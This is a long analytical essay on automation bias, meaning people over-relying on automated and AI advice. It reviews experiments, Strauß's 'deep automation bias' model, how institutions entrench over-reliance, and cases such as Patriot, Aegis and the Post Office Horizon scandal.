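The experiments count against automation bias if the term means deferring to machines more than to people. They don't settle the matter if it means following an automated output despite available evidence against it, because participants could have followed both human and automated advice too often. A citizen harmed by a wrong prediction has the same complaint whether or not the official would also have believed a human expert. But the comparison between human and automated advice does matter when deciding whether to replace experts with an algorithm. On this evidence, the replacement wouldn't make officials more deferential in each decision.

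### Following advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. In the second experiment, they varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

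Selective adherence can lead to discrimination even if a system's predictions are equally accurate for everyone, and an audit of the system alone would miss it. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. If officials accept 80 of the wrong flags in one group and 50 in the other, the first group suffers 60% more wrongful decisions.

Unlike the second experiment, the third found no selective adherence. Its participants were civil servants, which makes it the most relevant to officials. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Alternatively, civil servants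 may behave differently from the participants in the second experiment, or may have recognised what the researchers were testing.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some had an AI that discriminated by gender, and others had one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased decisions, but their own biases still influenced their choices.

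The equal rates of agreement are not very surprising, because a recommendation to hire a man over a similarly qualified woman can look reasonable on its own, and the discrimination becomes visible only across many recommendations. If each professional saw too few to notice a pattern, they didn't really have contrary evidence, and on the narrow account they didn't show automation bias. But the experiment still counts against relying on individual reviewers to detect this kind of fault.

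### Knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it

National security officials are hard to recruit for experiments, so researchers have tested the public instead. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

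This would matter for training, since a short course might move people from mild suspicion to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew and probably differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public with no military responsibility, so the result doesn't show how an officer would behave. It is still a reason to test short courses before relying on them.

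Beck and colleagues studied attitudes rather than knowledge, in more ordinary work. They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each participant saw ten tables, each on the same screen as the figure supposedly taken from it. The analysis covered the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

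Participants judged 66% to 68% of the figures correctly. Someone who accepted every figure would have been right in three of seven cases, or 43%, so most participants did not simply approve everything they saw. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules to spot.

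That 31% shouldn't be read as a measure of automation bias. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't separate undue deference from ordinary difficulty. Participants also did badly on one table where the AI's figure was correct but the rules made it look wrong. Only 21% judged it correctly and most wrongly rejected it, probably because they didn't understand the rules well enough.

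The comparisons between participants are more informative. About 1,230 of them had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. This fits one of Skitka's earlier results, in which faith in computers predicted compliance when all the evidence was easy to see. It is a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

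Beck and colleagues also tested the effort explanation by requiring some participants to enter the right number whenever they rejected the AI's. As the explanation predicts, these participants let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. Requiring extra work to disagree may therefore discourage careless objections as well as justified ones. Whether the AI's first three suggestions were correct or wrong made no clear difference, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants.

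### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains much of the variation between these experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Error-free AI advice | Score of 73.3% instead of 84.9%, with errors in half the cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Correct advice on other mammograms | 20% to 46% correct instead of about 80% |
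| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | No alerts | Withheld a safe medicine in 64% of cases instead of 7% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Own earlier estimate | 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants | The same advice from a human expert | No significant difference |

Comparing decisions made with wrong AI advice to those made with correct AI advice gives large effects, because the difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice. Comparing them to decisions made with no advice isolates the harm. Comparing AI advice with human advice measures only how much more people defer to machines than to humans, and that difference may be zero even if people defer far too much to both.

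Researchers also differ in how they count errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging by trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Some of those trainees would have made the same mistake without the AI, as some pilots in the engine-fire study did when they used a paper checklist.

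The rate of planted errors matters too. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main mammogram test and half of the cases for one group in Qazi's trial. To see what this does to the result, let A be people's accuracy without advice, R their accuracy with right advice, W their accuracy with wrong advice, and e the share of advice that is wrong. People do better with the system than without it when:

(1 − e) × R + e × W > A

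which is the same as:

e < (R − A) / (R − W)

For the inexperienced radiologists, R was about 80% and W about 20%. If they would have been right 70% of the time without advice, the system helps them when it is wrong in fewer than about 17% of cases. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, they would be right 62% of the time, which is worse than without advice. At an error rate of 5%, they would be right 77% of the time, even though each wrong suggestion would mislead them just as easily.

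If their unaided accuracy had been 60%, they would have been slightly better off with the system even at a 30% error rate. We therefore need the unaided figure to tell whether the tool did harm, and the published comparison between right and wrong suggestions doesn't include it. Some other experiments measure unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.

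The calculation also assumes that W stays the same as errors become rarer, but it may not, because people check a reliable system less. If so, experiments that plant many errors could underestimate the share of errors people accept in routine work, even though they exaggerate how many errors people face.

### From experiments to routine work

According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor can ask another question, order a test or see the patient again next week, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake. But the doctor also has other patients waiting and isn't expecting a test of their judgment. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

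Trials in routine care can show whether a tool helps overall. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group.

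This is compatible with the eye-tracking experiment, in which readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Suppose the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone might find 7 of those 10, but only 4 with the AI. If the AI also raises the number they find among the other 90 from 67 to 76, they will find 80 cancers in total instead of 74. Three women would miss an early diagnosis because of over-reliance, even though the programme as a whole improved. MASAI measured the overall result but not how often radiologists deferred to the AI, so it can't show whether this happened.

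There is much less evidence of this kind for public offices. In a review of automation bias in public administration, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that the law divides decisions into fully automated and human ones, and relies on the human to make decisions fair and sound. They argue that people can't be relied on to do this because of automation bias. They infer this from psychological research, much of it from other fields, and did not measure how often caseworkers follow wrong advice.

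*Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, a project poster from FernUniversität in Hagen, names three factors behind automation bias: how hard the system's output is to verify, whether the user is able to verify it, and the user's working conditions. It adds that strength in one factor doesn't make up for weakness in another. For instance, a well-trained caseworker with no time to open the file is no more able to catch a mistake than an untrained one.

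If that is right, experiments on individuals can miss the factor that matters most in an organisation. Experimenters usually give participants a manageable number of cases, access to the evidence and permission to disagree with the system. An employer can take away any of these, and may do so for thousands of decisions at once. Researchers could test some of this by randomly varying caseloads or override rules across real offices and rechecking a sample of decisions. None of the experiments described here did so, and their error rates can't be assumed to apply to a benefits office or a bank.

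## How does the broad account differ from the narrow one?

On the narrow account, automation bias requires a person who could have noticed that the system was wrong. Stefan Strauß, a researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, is more concerned with situations where nobody can notice, or where those who do notice can't intervene. He calls this risk "deep automation bias", after deep learning, a method in which software finds patterns in data through many layers of calculation instead of following a programmer's rules.

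Strauß (2018), in *From Big Data to Deep Learning*, introduced the term to describe two connected problems. People tend to trust automated technology blindly, and the technology is becoming so complex that even experts struggle to check it. This complexity makes blind trust worse, because someone who can't work out how a system reached its answer is tempted to assume that the system works.

Strauß (2021), in *Deep Automation Bias*, turned this idea into a model of causes. In another article that year, *Don't let me be misunderstood*, he named a mismatch between the system's behaviour and its users' practices as a key trigger. Strauß (2024) applied much the same model to offices in *CAIL*, a report on AI at work for Vienna's Chamber of Labour. CAIL stands for "critical AI literacy", the ability to judge what an AI system can do, interpret its output and know when to intervene. He has kept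 the term "deep automation bias", and a short UNESCO text from 2025 has "(Deep) Automation Bias" in its title. The text is listed on the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) project page *Artificial Intelligence and the Shaping of Democracy*.

### The model

Strauß's model has a system side and a user side. The system's behaviour depends on its data and learning method, how usable it is, and how far people can see and verify what it does. Users' behaviour depends on their skills, practical experience, resources (including time and knowledge), and awareness that something could go wrong.

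An opaque system leaves its users unsure whether an output is right, and rushed or inexperienced users are less likely to resolve that doubt. Better usability doesn't necessarily help, because a system can be pleasant to use and still be impossible to control.

The model also has two dimensions of risk. One is blind trust and misreading of the output, which is close to automation bias in the narrow sense. The other is weak control and limited ability to act, so a person may see that the system is wrong and still be unable to stop it.

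Strauß illustrates weak control with an autopilot. An ordinary autopilot follows rules and gives pilots the information they need to check it and take over. Pilots can still rely on it too much, but training and good design reduce that risk. He then imagines an autopilot that uses deep learning to keep changing the route, with no effective way for the pilot to intervene. Even a pilot who understood exactly what the autopilot was doing would always lag behind, and any correction would conflict with the autopilot's next decision.

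On the narrow account, this pilot isn't biased, because the pilot has rejected the system's output but can't act on that judgment. The example also combines two faults, unpredictable behaviour and the lack of an override. An ordinary autopilot without an override would be dangerous too, so the example shows why control matters but doesn't show that deep learning causes the danger.

According to Strauß, the risk grows with the mismatch between what a system does and how people use or understand it. The mismatch can take several forms:

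- The input is wrong, or it is right but users can't make sense of it.
- The output is wrong and nobody corrects it.
- The system works as designed, but its output is opaque or doesn't suit the setting.

Every model simplifies reality, so some mismatch with it is unavoidable. Strauß regards this mismatch as harmless as long as people can predict and interpret the system's behaviour and step in when necessary. The danger comes from mismatches that nobody detects or corrects.

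### How the problem can feed itself

Strauß thinks these conditions can reinforce one another. People who work with an unpredictable system make unreliable decisions and come under pressure to adapt to it. They accept its faults because they see no better choice, and the more they depend on it, the harder it is to keep alternatives open.

In the 2024 report, Strauß describes how this could happen in a workplace. Staff change their established practices to suit the system, but also keep using the old ones because the work still has to get done. Doing both takes extra time, so software that was supposed to save work adds to it. Since lack of time is one of the causes in his model, the staff are then even less able to check the output.

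Whether the loss of checking time keeps growing depends on how many extra mistakes each lost hour lets through (m) and how many hours each mistake takes to fix (r). Suppose a new system takes 10 hours a week away from an office's checking. Fixing the resulting mistakes takes another 10 × m × r hours, which also come out of checking time, and so on. If m = 0.4 and r = 1, the total loss settles at about 17 hours a week. If m stays the same but r = 3, each round is larger than the last, and the loss grows until the office has no checking time left, hires more staff or gives up the system.

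Strauß gives no figures for these links. For the 2024 report, he interviewed 12 experts from fields such as journalism, finance and medicine, and discussed interim results in two workshops with employee representatives and labour experts. All 12 confirmed that people misjudge AI results. This supports one part of the circle, but it doesn't show that any organisation has gone through all of it.

### Why he calls it a metarisk and a wicked problem

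Strauß uses "metarisk" to mean a risk that leads to further risks. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is likely to do more damage if nobody can tell it is happening. He argues that AI systems can have many kinds of bias but they all involve automation, so people should start by asking what a system automates and who can still scrutinise it.

The term "wicked problem" comes from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who used it in 1973 for problems of planning and public policy. Such a problem has no definitive formulation, no clear point at which it is solved and no final test of a solution, and it is usually a symptom of another problem. Strauß accepts that some of this description doesn't fit an AI system considered purely as software, but he thinks the description does fit the decision to use one in a hospital or personnel department, where people disagree about what the system should achieve.

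He concludes that technical "debiasing", or removing skew from a system's data or outputs, can't solve the problem, partly because it removes a symptom while people still disagree about what counts as fair. He also argues that a system that automatically corrects its own bias may become harder to understand, hiding both the bias and the correction.

The first reason is sound, but it shows only that debiasing isn't enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, a fairer AI reduced discrimination that human oversight had failed to prevent. The second reason applies to systems that keep adjusting themselves, but a developer who removes one variable and tests the result before release doesn't make the system more opaque.

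### The two accounts compared

| | Narrow account | Broad account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what is biased? | A person who follows an output or its silence | The combination of a system, its users and their working conditions |
| What counts as evidence of bias? | The person could reasonably have checked information that contradicted the system | The system's behaviour doesn't fit its use, and nobody detects or corrects this |
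| What causes it? | Saving effort and trusting the system too much | The same causes, plus opacity, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of skills, time or control |
| What if there is no time to check? | It is not automation bias | Lack of time is one of the causes |
| What is the remedy? | Get the user to look at contrary evidence and take it seriously | Review the system regularly in use, teach critical AI literacy and make sure people can intervene |

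The remedies in the two accounts overlap, since a user who understands a system's limits is better able to question a particular output. But Strauß also wants people other than the user to review the system, and to take it out of operation while serious legal or ethical doubts remain.

### The applicant without a bookshelf

Strauß's main example is hiring software that journalists at the German broadcaster BR investigated in 2021. The software scored applicants on video, and it rated a person as better qualified when they were in front of a bookshelf. Strauß says that deep automation bias occurs if a personnel officer accepts the software's preselection uncritically because they don't know about the problem or don't care.

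On the narrow account, whether the officer shows automation bias depends on what they could see. Suppose the software rejects an applicant whose CV shows the experience the job requires. An officer who could easily open the CV but doesn't bother shows weak automation bias. An officer who reads it, concludes that the applicant is well qualified and rejects them anyway, just because the software did, shows strong automation bias. But an officer who receives only a list of the names that passed isn't biased, because they have nothing to compare with the software's verdict, and the employer is responsible for that arrangement.

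On the broad account, all three cases are the same problem, because in each one the applicant loses a fair chance and nobody notices. This covers what matters to the applicant but leaves out a difference that matters to the employer. The employer can fix the first case by getting officers to open the files they already have, but can fix the third only by giving officers the files.

A careful officer with full access could still miss the bookshelf effect, because it can't be seen in a single rejection. Suppose the software rejects 50% of applicants with a bookshelf and 60% of equally qualified applicants without one. The officer would have to compare nearly 400 applicants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test. At 20 applicants a week, half of them with bookshelves, that would take about nine months, and the officer would first have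 to think of recording the bookshelves. The employer could find the fault in an afternoon by submitting the same video with different backgrounds.

So an organisation may be able to obtain evidence that no individual user of its software can. This is the best reason to look beyond the individual user, and we can still hold that bias involves neglected evidence. We can ask what an employer could reasonably have checked, just as we do with a pilot.

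### People who have no time to check

The accounts conflict most directly over people who have no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence only if a person with the right expertise could recognise it by making their best effort, so they exclude the Israeli analysts mentioned earlier, who reportedly approved targets within seconds. In Strauß's model, lack of time and high workload cause over-reliance, so the same analysts would be a clear case.

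Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that time limits and workload influence how much automation bias people show, which gives their definition an odd consequence. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes. An analyst who has twelve minutes and skips it shows automation bias. If the available time falls towards ten minutes, more analysts will probably skip the check, and the measured bias will rise. Once they have only 20 seconds, they can't do a proper check, so by definition they show no bias, although more wrong targets get through than before.

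This consequence is acceptable if the purpose is to decide whether an analyst was at fault, because nobody is to blame for omitting an impossible check. The narrow account also keeps attention on the commanders who set the pace. If investigators called the result a bias, the obvious response might be to retrain the analysts. Strauß warns of "agency laundering", in which people avoid responsibility for ethical problems by treating them as technical ones, and his own broad term could be misused in a similar way.

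The narrow definition is much less suitable for deciding whether a safeguard works, because that depends on how many wrong outputs the analysts would stop, regardless of why they miss the rest. An inspector who measured only automation bias under this definition could report an improvement after the army had made checking impossible.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar exception for people who defer because of pressure from their institution. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't think tools for predicting future offending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. They also cite NarxCare, a system that American doctors consult about prescriptions. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could lose their licence.

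A judge who doubts a tool but uses it for protection doesn't trust it blindly. The second dimension of Strauß's model, limited ability to act, describes this behaviour better, especially for the doctors, though not perfectly, because judges and doctors can still overrule the system if they accept the consequences. They may see the system's weaknesses clearly, so "bias" is a misleading word for their behaviour, and the penalty for disagreeing needs to change.

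### Is it just the narrow account on a larger scale?

One can worry about institutions without adopting Strauß's theory. CSET defines automation bias as an individual's tendency but adds that harm can follow when "individuals and organizations" favour a system's output over contradictory information. The project poster from FernUniversität in Hagen describes a leverage effect, in which widespread use of automated systems in education or welfare multiplies the consequences of individual bias. On this view, a thousand biased caseworkers do a thousand times the damage of one, so explaining the larger harm requires no new concept.

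But an institution can rely on a system too much even if none of its staff are biased. In the earlier benefits example, a wrong decision cost €5,000 and a €30 check caught 80% of mistakes. At an error rate of 0.5%, officials were right to skip the check if there were no warning signs. Suppose the agency handles a million claims a year and a software update raises the error rate to 5%. If officials have no way of knowing this, they will keep skipping checks, and their reasoning will still be sound given what they know. The agency will make 50,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 5,000.

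The agency could have found out by rechecking 2,000 random claims, at a cost of €60,000. It would have found about 80 mistakes instead of the expected 8. The extra mistakes cost €225 million a year, so not taking the sample is a serious failure. It isn't any caseworker's failure, so counting biased individuals and multiplying would miss it.

### Does the concept combine too many problems?

One objection to the broad account is that it puts opacity, dependence on technology and algorithmic bias under one name, even though these problems need different remedies. Better explanations may help with opacity, and a working manual procedure helps with dependence, but neither removes skew from a system's data.

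Strauß's early work is open to this objection. In his discussion of deep automation bias, he describes a facial recognition system that police used at a Champions League game in Wales. It produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297, or about 93%, were wrong. The system was very inaccurate, but this does not show that anyone relied on it too much. If officers had looked at each match and dismissed the wrong ones, there would have been no automation bias of any kind. Similarly, ÖAW's *Technology Competence for the Constructive Use of AI-Based Technology in Companies*, which describes the project behind the 2024 report, treats the complexity and opacity of technology as one of the "levels" of automation bias itself.

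The role of the mismatch is also unclear. The 2021 articles describe it sometimes as the trigger of deep automation bias, sometimes as the bias itself, and sometimes as a danger that follows from it. The mismatch also resembles "emergent bias", an older idea that Strauß discusses. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used that term in 1996 for bias that arises when a system doesn't fit its users or its setting.

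The best reply is that a model can include several causes without treating them as the same thing. Doctors count smoking and high blood pressure as separate factors when they estimate the risk of heart disease. Opacity and dependence can likewise be separate causes of a single outcome. But the reply works only if the outcome has its own definition. One workable definition is that an organisation keeps relying on a system when evidence the organisation could reasonably have obtained would have shown that it shouldn't. On that definition, algorithmic bias is one of the faults that can go unnoticed, and the facial recognition figures alone don't prove over-reliance.

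### Can it be measured or refuted?

Strauß's model has no scale and no weights for its factors, so we can't use it to calculate whether one office is at greater risk than another. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the model. If staff trust a system too much, that fits the first dimension, and if they distrust it but can't control it, that fits the second. Even if a review finds nothing wrong, there could still be an undetected mismatch.

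Strauß presents the model only as a heuristic, a practical guide to where problems may lie. Such a guide can be useful without being a theory that an experiment could refute. According to the 2024 report, if the answers to all his review questions are favourable, there is no recognisable risk in that particular use, but the system may still contain errors.

That defence doesn't cover his claims about causes, which he takes largely from research on the narrow kind of bias. Some of that research doesn't fit his model well. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes of mind more frequent in the pathology experiment, and interruptions made no clear difference in the prescribing experiment. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining an aid's mistakes increased trust in it, which suggests that more transparency can increase over-reliance, whereas in Strauß's model it should reduce the risk.

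Researchers could test the broad account more directly by planting harmless errors in a system's output and recording whether anyone in the organisation finds them. Suppose they plant 50, and within a month caseworkers find 10, internal auditors find 15 and complaints reveal 5. The organisation has missed 20, or 40%. Researchers could then give some offices more time, a clearer view of the system or more authority to overrule it, and see whether the share of missed errors falls. If none of these changes made a difference, Strauß would be wrong about the causes.

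### Does it apply only to AI?

Strauß distinguishes AI from older automation by its unpredictability. He argues that rule-based systems, however complex, behave predictably, so experts can verify them. Systems that learn can change how they work, and even their developers may not understand the result.

However, simple rule-based systems have also led public institutions into serious and lasting errors, as in Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme. The classic example of automation bias involved an electronic checklist that did not learn. Strauß's contrast is also too sharp, because many deep learning systems, though they may be hard to understand, stop learning before anyone uses them and change only when the developer releases an update.

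A rule can also be verifiable without anyone having verified it. A caseworker who can't see the rule gains little from a programmer's ability to read it. Strauß almost concedes this when he writes that the difference "might be irrelevant" to non-expert users, who need an expert's help in either case.

The most plausible defence of his distinction is that faults are harder to investigate in a learned system than in a written rule. An expert who obtains a faulty rule can read it, show why it is wrong and identify everyone it affected. With a learned system, the expert may need to test thousands of cases to establish a pattern, and may still not know what produced it. Over-reliance could therefore begin just as easily with either kind of system but be harder to prove and correct with AI. If so, machine learning makes the problem worse but isn't part of its definition, and the broad account should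 cover a badly designed spreadsheet as well as a neural network.

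## How does over-reliance become part of an institution?

An organisation can come to over-rely on a system through decisions that look like ordinary management. Managers raise the number of cases staff must close per day, ask them to explain when they depart from the system's output, or stop training people to do what the software now does. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but together they can leave an office where nobody checks the system or could easily do the work without it.

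### Targets, override rules and who bears the loss

Workload targets limit how many AI recommendations staff have time to check. Suppose a caseworker has 420 minutes a day and needs 6 minutes to process each recommendation, plus another 15 to check one against the file. A target of 40 cases leaves 180 minutes, enough to check 12 cases, or 30%. A target of 60 leaves 60 minutes, enough to check 4 cases, or 7%. A target of 70 leaves no time for checking. The manager who raised the target sees the extra closed cases immediately, but the extra mistakes come to light months later, if ever.

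Some organisations also require reasons for overriding a system but not for accepting its advice. A good argument for this is that careless overrides do harm. But if writing the reasons takes another 10 minutes, a caseworker with 60 spare minutes has time for only two checks that end in disagreement. Beck and colleagues saw a small version of this effect in an experiment. People let more errors through when they had to supply the right number themselves.

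Requiring staff to give reasons for overriding the system also means that auditors can find badly reasoned overrides but have no record of why staff accepted its other outputs. Officials are also more exposed to personal blame for a mistaken override than for following the system when it is wrong, because following it is the standard procedure.

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and clerks could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks did so in fewer than 1% of cases. A rate that low means either that the software was very accurate or that clerks rarely questioned it. This is a rare figure from routine work, but it doesn't prove over-reliance, because nobody established how many of the categories were wrong.

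Whether an agency keeps checking also depends on who bears the loss. In the earlier benefits example, a check cost €30 and was worth €80 when the system was wrong in 2% of cases. That calculation counted the whole €5,000 loss from a wrong decision. If the claimant bears 80% of the loss, the check is worth only €16 to the agency, so an agency that considers only its own budget will stop checking. The incentive is worse when the system calculates debts, because a payment from a citizen who didn't owe the debt appears in the agency's accounts as money recovered.

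### Many hands

In a large organisation, one team buys the software, another decides what its scores mean, a supplier maintains it and a caseworker acts on it. Each can reasonably suppose that someone else has tested it. When the software fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", meaning a human operator who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

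Elish based the idea on cases such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, so we can't use it to estimate how often operators take the blame unfairly. But it does explain how over-reliance can continue after a scandal. An organisation that dismisses or retrains one caseworker can regard the matter as closed, even though the next caseworker will have the same software and target.

People who share a task with a machine may also feel less need to step in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control. Drivers' stated intentions are weak evidence about caseworkers, but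 they suggest that telling people they are responsible may not make them check the machine's work.

Having a second person check does not necessarily prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared students working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training focused on automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. In a 2001 follow-up with professional aircrews, the bias persisted in crews and training made no difference.

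If two people each independently miss 60% of a system's mistakes, together they will miss only 36%. But if both rely on the same display, or each assumes that the other is watching, the pair may still miss 60%. The crew results look more like the second case. A public office that adds a second signature to each decision may therefore gain very little. It might do better if the second official read the original file without seeing the system's answer, but the crew experiments didn't test that.

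### Losing the ability to work without the system

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. They get less practice but must handle the hardest situations. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned from running it by hand, while their successors never had them. An organisation can therefore run an automated system safely for years and become less safe as its older staff retire.

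Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) offer some direct evidence in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

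The drop is hard to put down to chance, but the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. That would help explain why, even with AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the doctors had found without it a few months earlier. Either the AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, or the patients or the workload had changed, in which case only part of the six-point drop would be lost skill. Three months is also a very short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI's prompts and looked less carefully when they had none.

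When an organisation disbands the team that did the work by hand, it loses the people as well as the skill. Switching off a faulty system then means providing no service at all, so managers have a strong reason to explain away evidence that the system is wrong.

### Patriot and Aegis

CSET groups the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Its example of the user level is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which owners may learn about from an update note they can skip. For technical design, it compares Airbus, which sets limits that pilots can't exceed, with Boeing, which generally warns pilots but lets them go past the limits. Neither approach has prevented every accident, and after an Air France Airbus crashed in 2009, some investigators and commentators worried that so much protection was eroding pilots' skills.

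CSET compares two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which can detect, identify and fire at a target without human input, though a person can halt the attack. The Army told Patriot crews to use the automatic mode by default and trained them largely through rote drills. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq in 2003, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the target, and that person confirmed the wrong one.

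The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them in a training manual that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

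This comparison shows that two organisations can run very similar equipment in opposite ways. It is weaker evidence that the Army's approach caused more deaths, because the incidents are few and the two services face different threats. In its guidance, the Army justified the automatic mode on the grounds that crews have little time to stop a ballistic missile, so the default didn't come only from habitual trust. The Navy manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it can't show that the crew had been taught to doubt the system.

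### How to tell over-reliance from other causes

Military crews at least had no reason to want the system to be wrong. A public agency may benefit from its software's mistakes, so when it sticks to a faulty system there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | What the people in charge thought | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | The system was right | They had contrary information within reach and ignored or sincerely discounted it |
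| Deliberate policy | The results were acceptable, or the law required them | They chose the rule knowing what it would do |
| Cost-cutting | Checking wasn't worth the money | Budget papers, savings targets and cuts to the staff who checked |
| Concealment | The system was faulty, and outsiders shouldn't find out | Withheld advice, misleading statements or destroyed records |

An organisation can move from one of these to another. Its managers may honestly believe the system's output at first, learn that the system is faulty, and then hide the fault to avoid the consequences. So the most useful evidence is usually a dated document showing who knew what and what they did next.

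### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon reported money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable, and it brought many of the resulting prosecutions itself. CSET counts 736 wrongful prosecutions. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000, which includes cases that other prosecutors brought. Parliament quashed more than 900 convictions in May 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts redress so far at over £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people.

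CSET presents Horizon as a notable case of automation bias, because the people who used its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of subpostmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. That may well describe the early years. An investigator who saw only the branch accounts had little reason to suspect a bug, although so many respectable people insisted they hadn't taken anything that the possibility should have been considered.

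Over-reliance is a poor description of the Post Office's later conduct over Horizon, its accounting system, because the evidence suggests that some people there knew about its faults and tried to hide them. In October 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster, and the judge sent her to prison. By then, Post Office staff had notes about a fault that was corrupting the accounts of dozens of branches, but her defence never saw them. In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs and hadn't told the courts. The following month, Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.

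The Post Office was still defending Horizon in a civil case in December 2019, when Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in the system had created false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and to disclose evidence. Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

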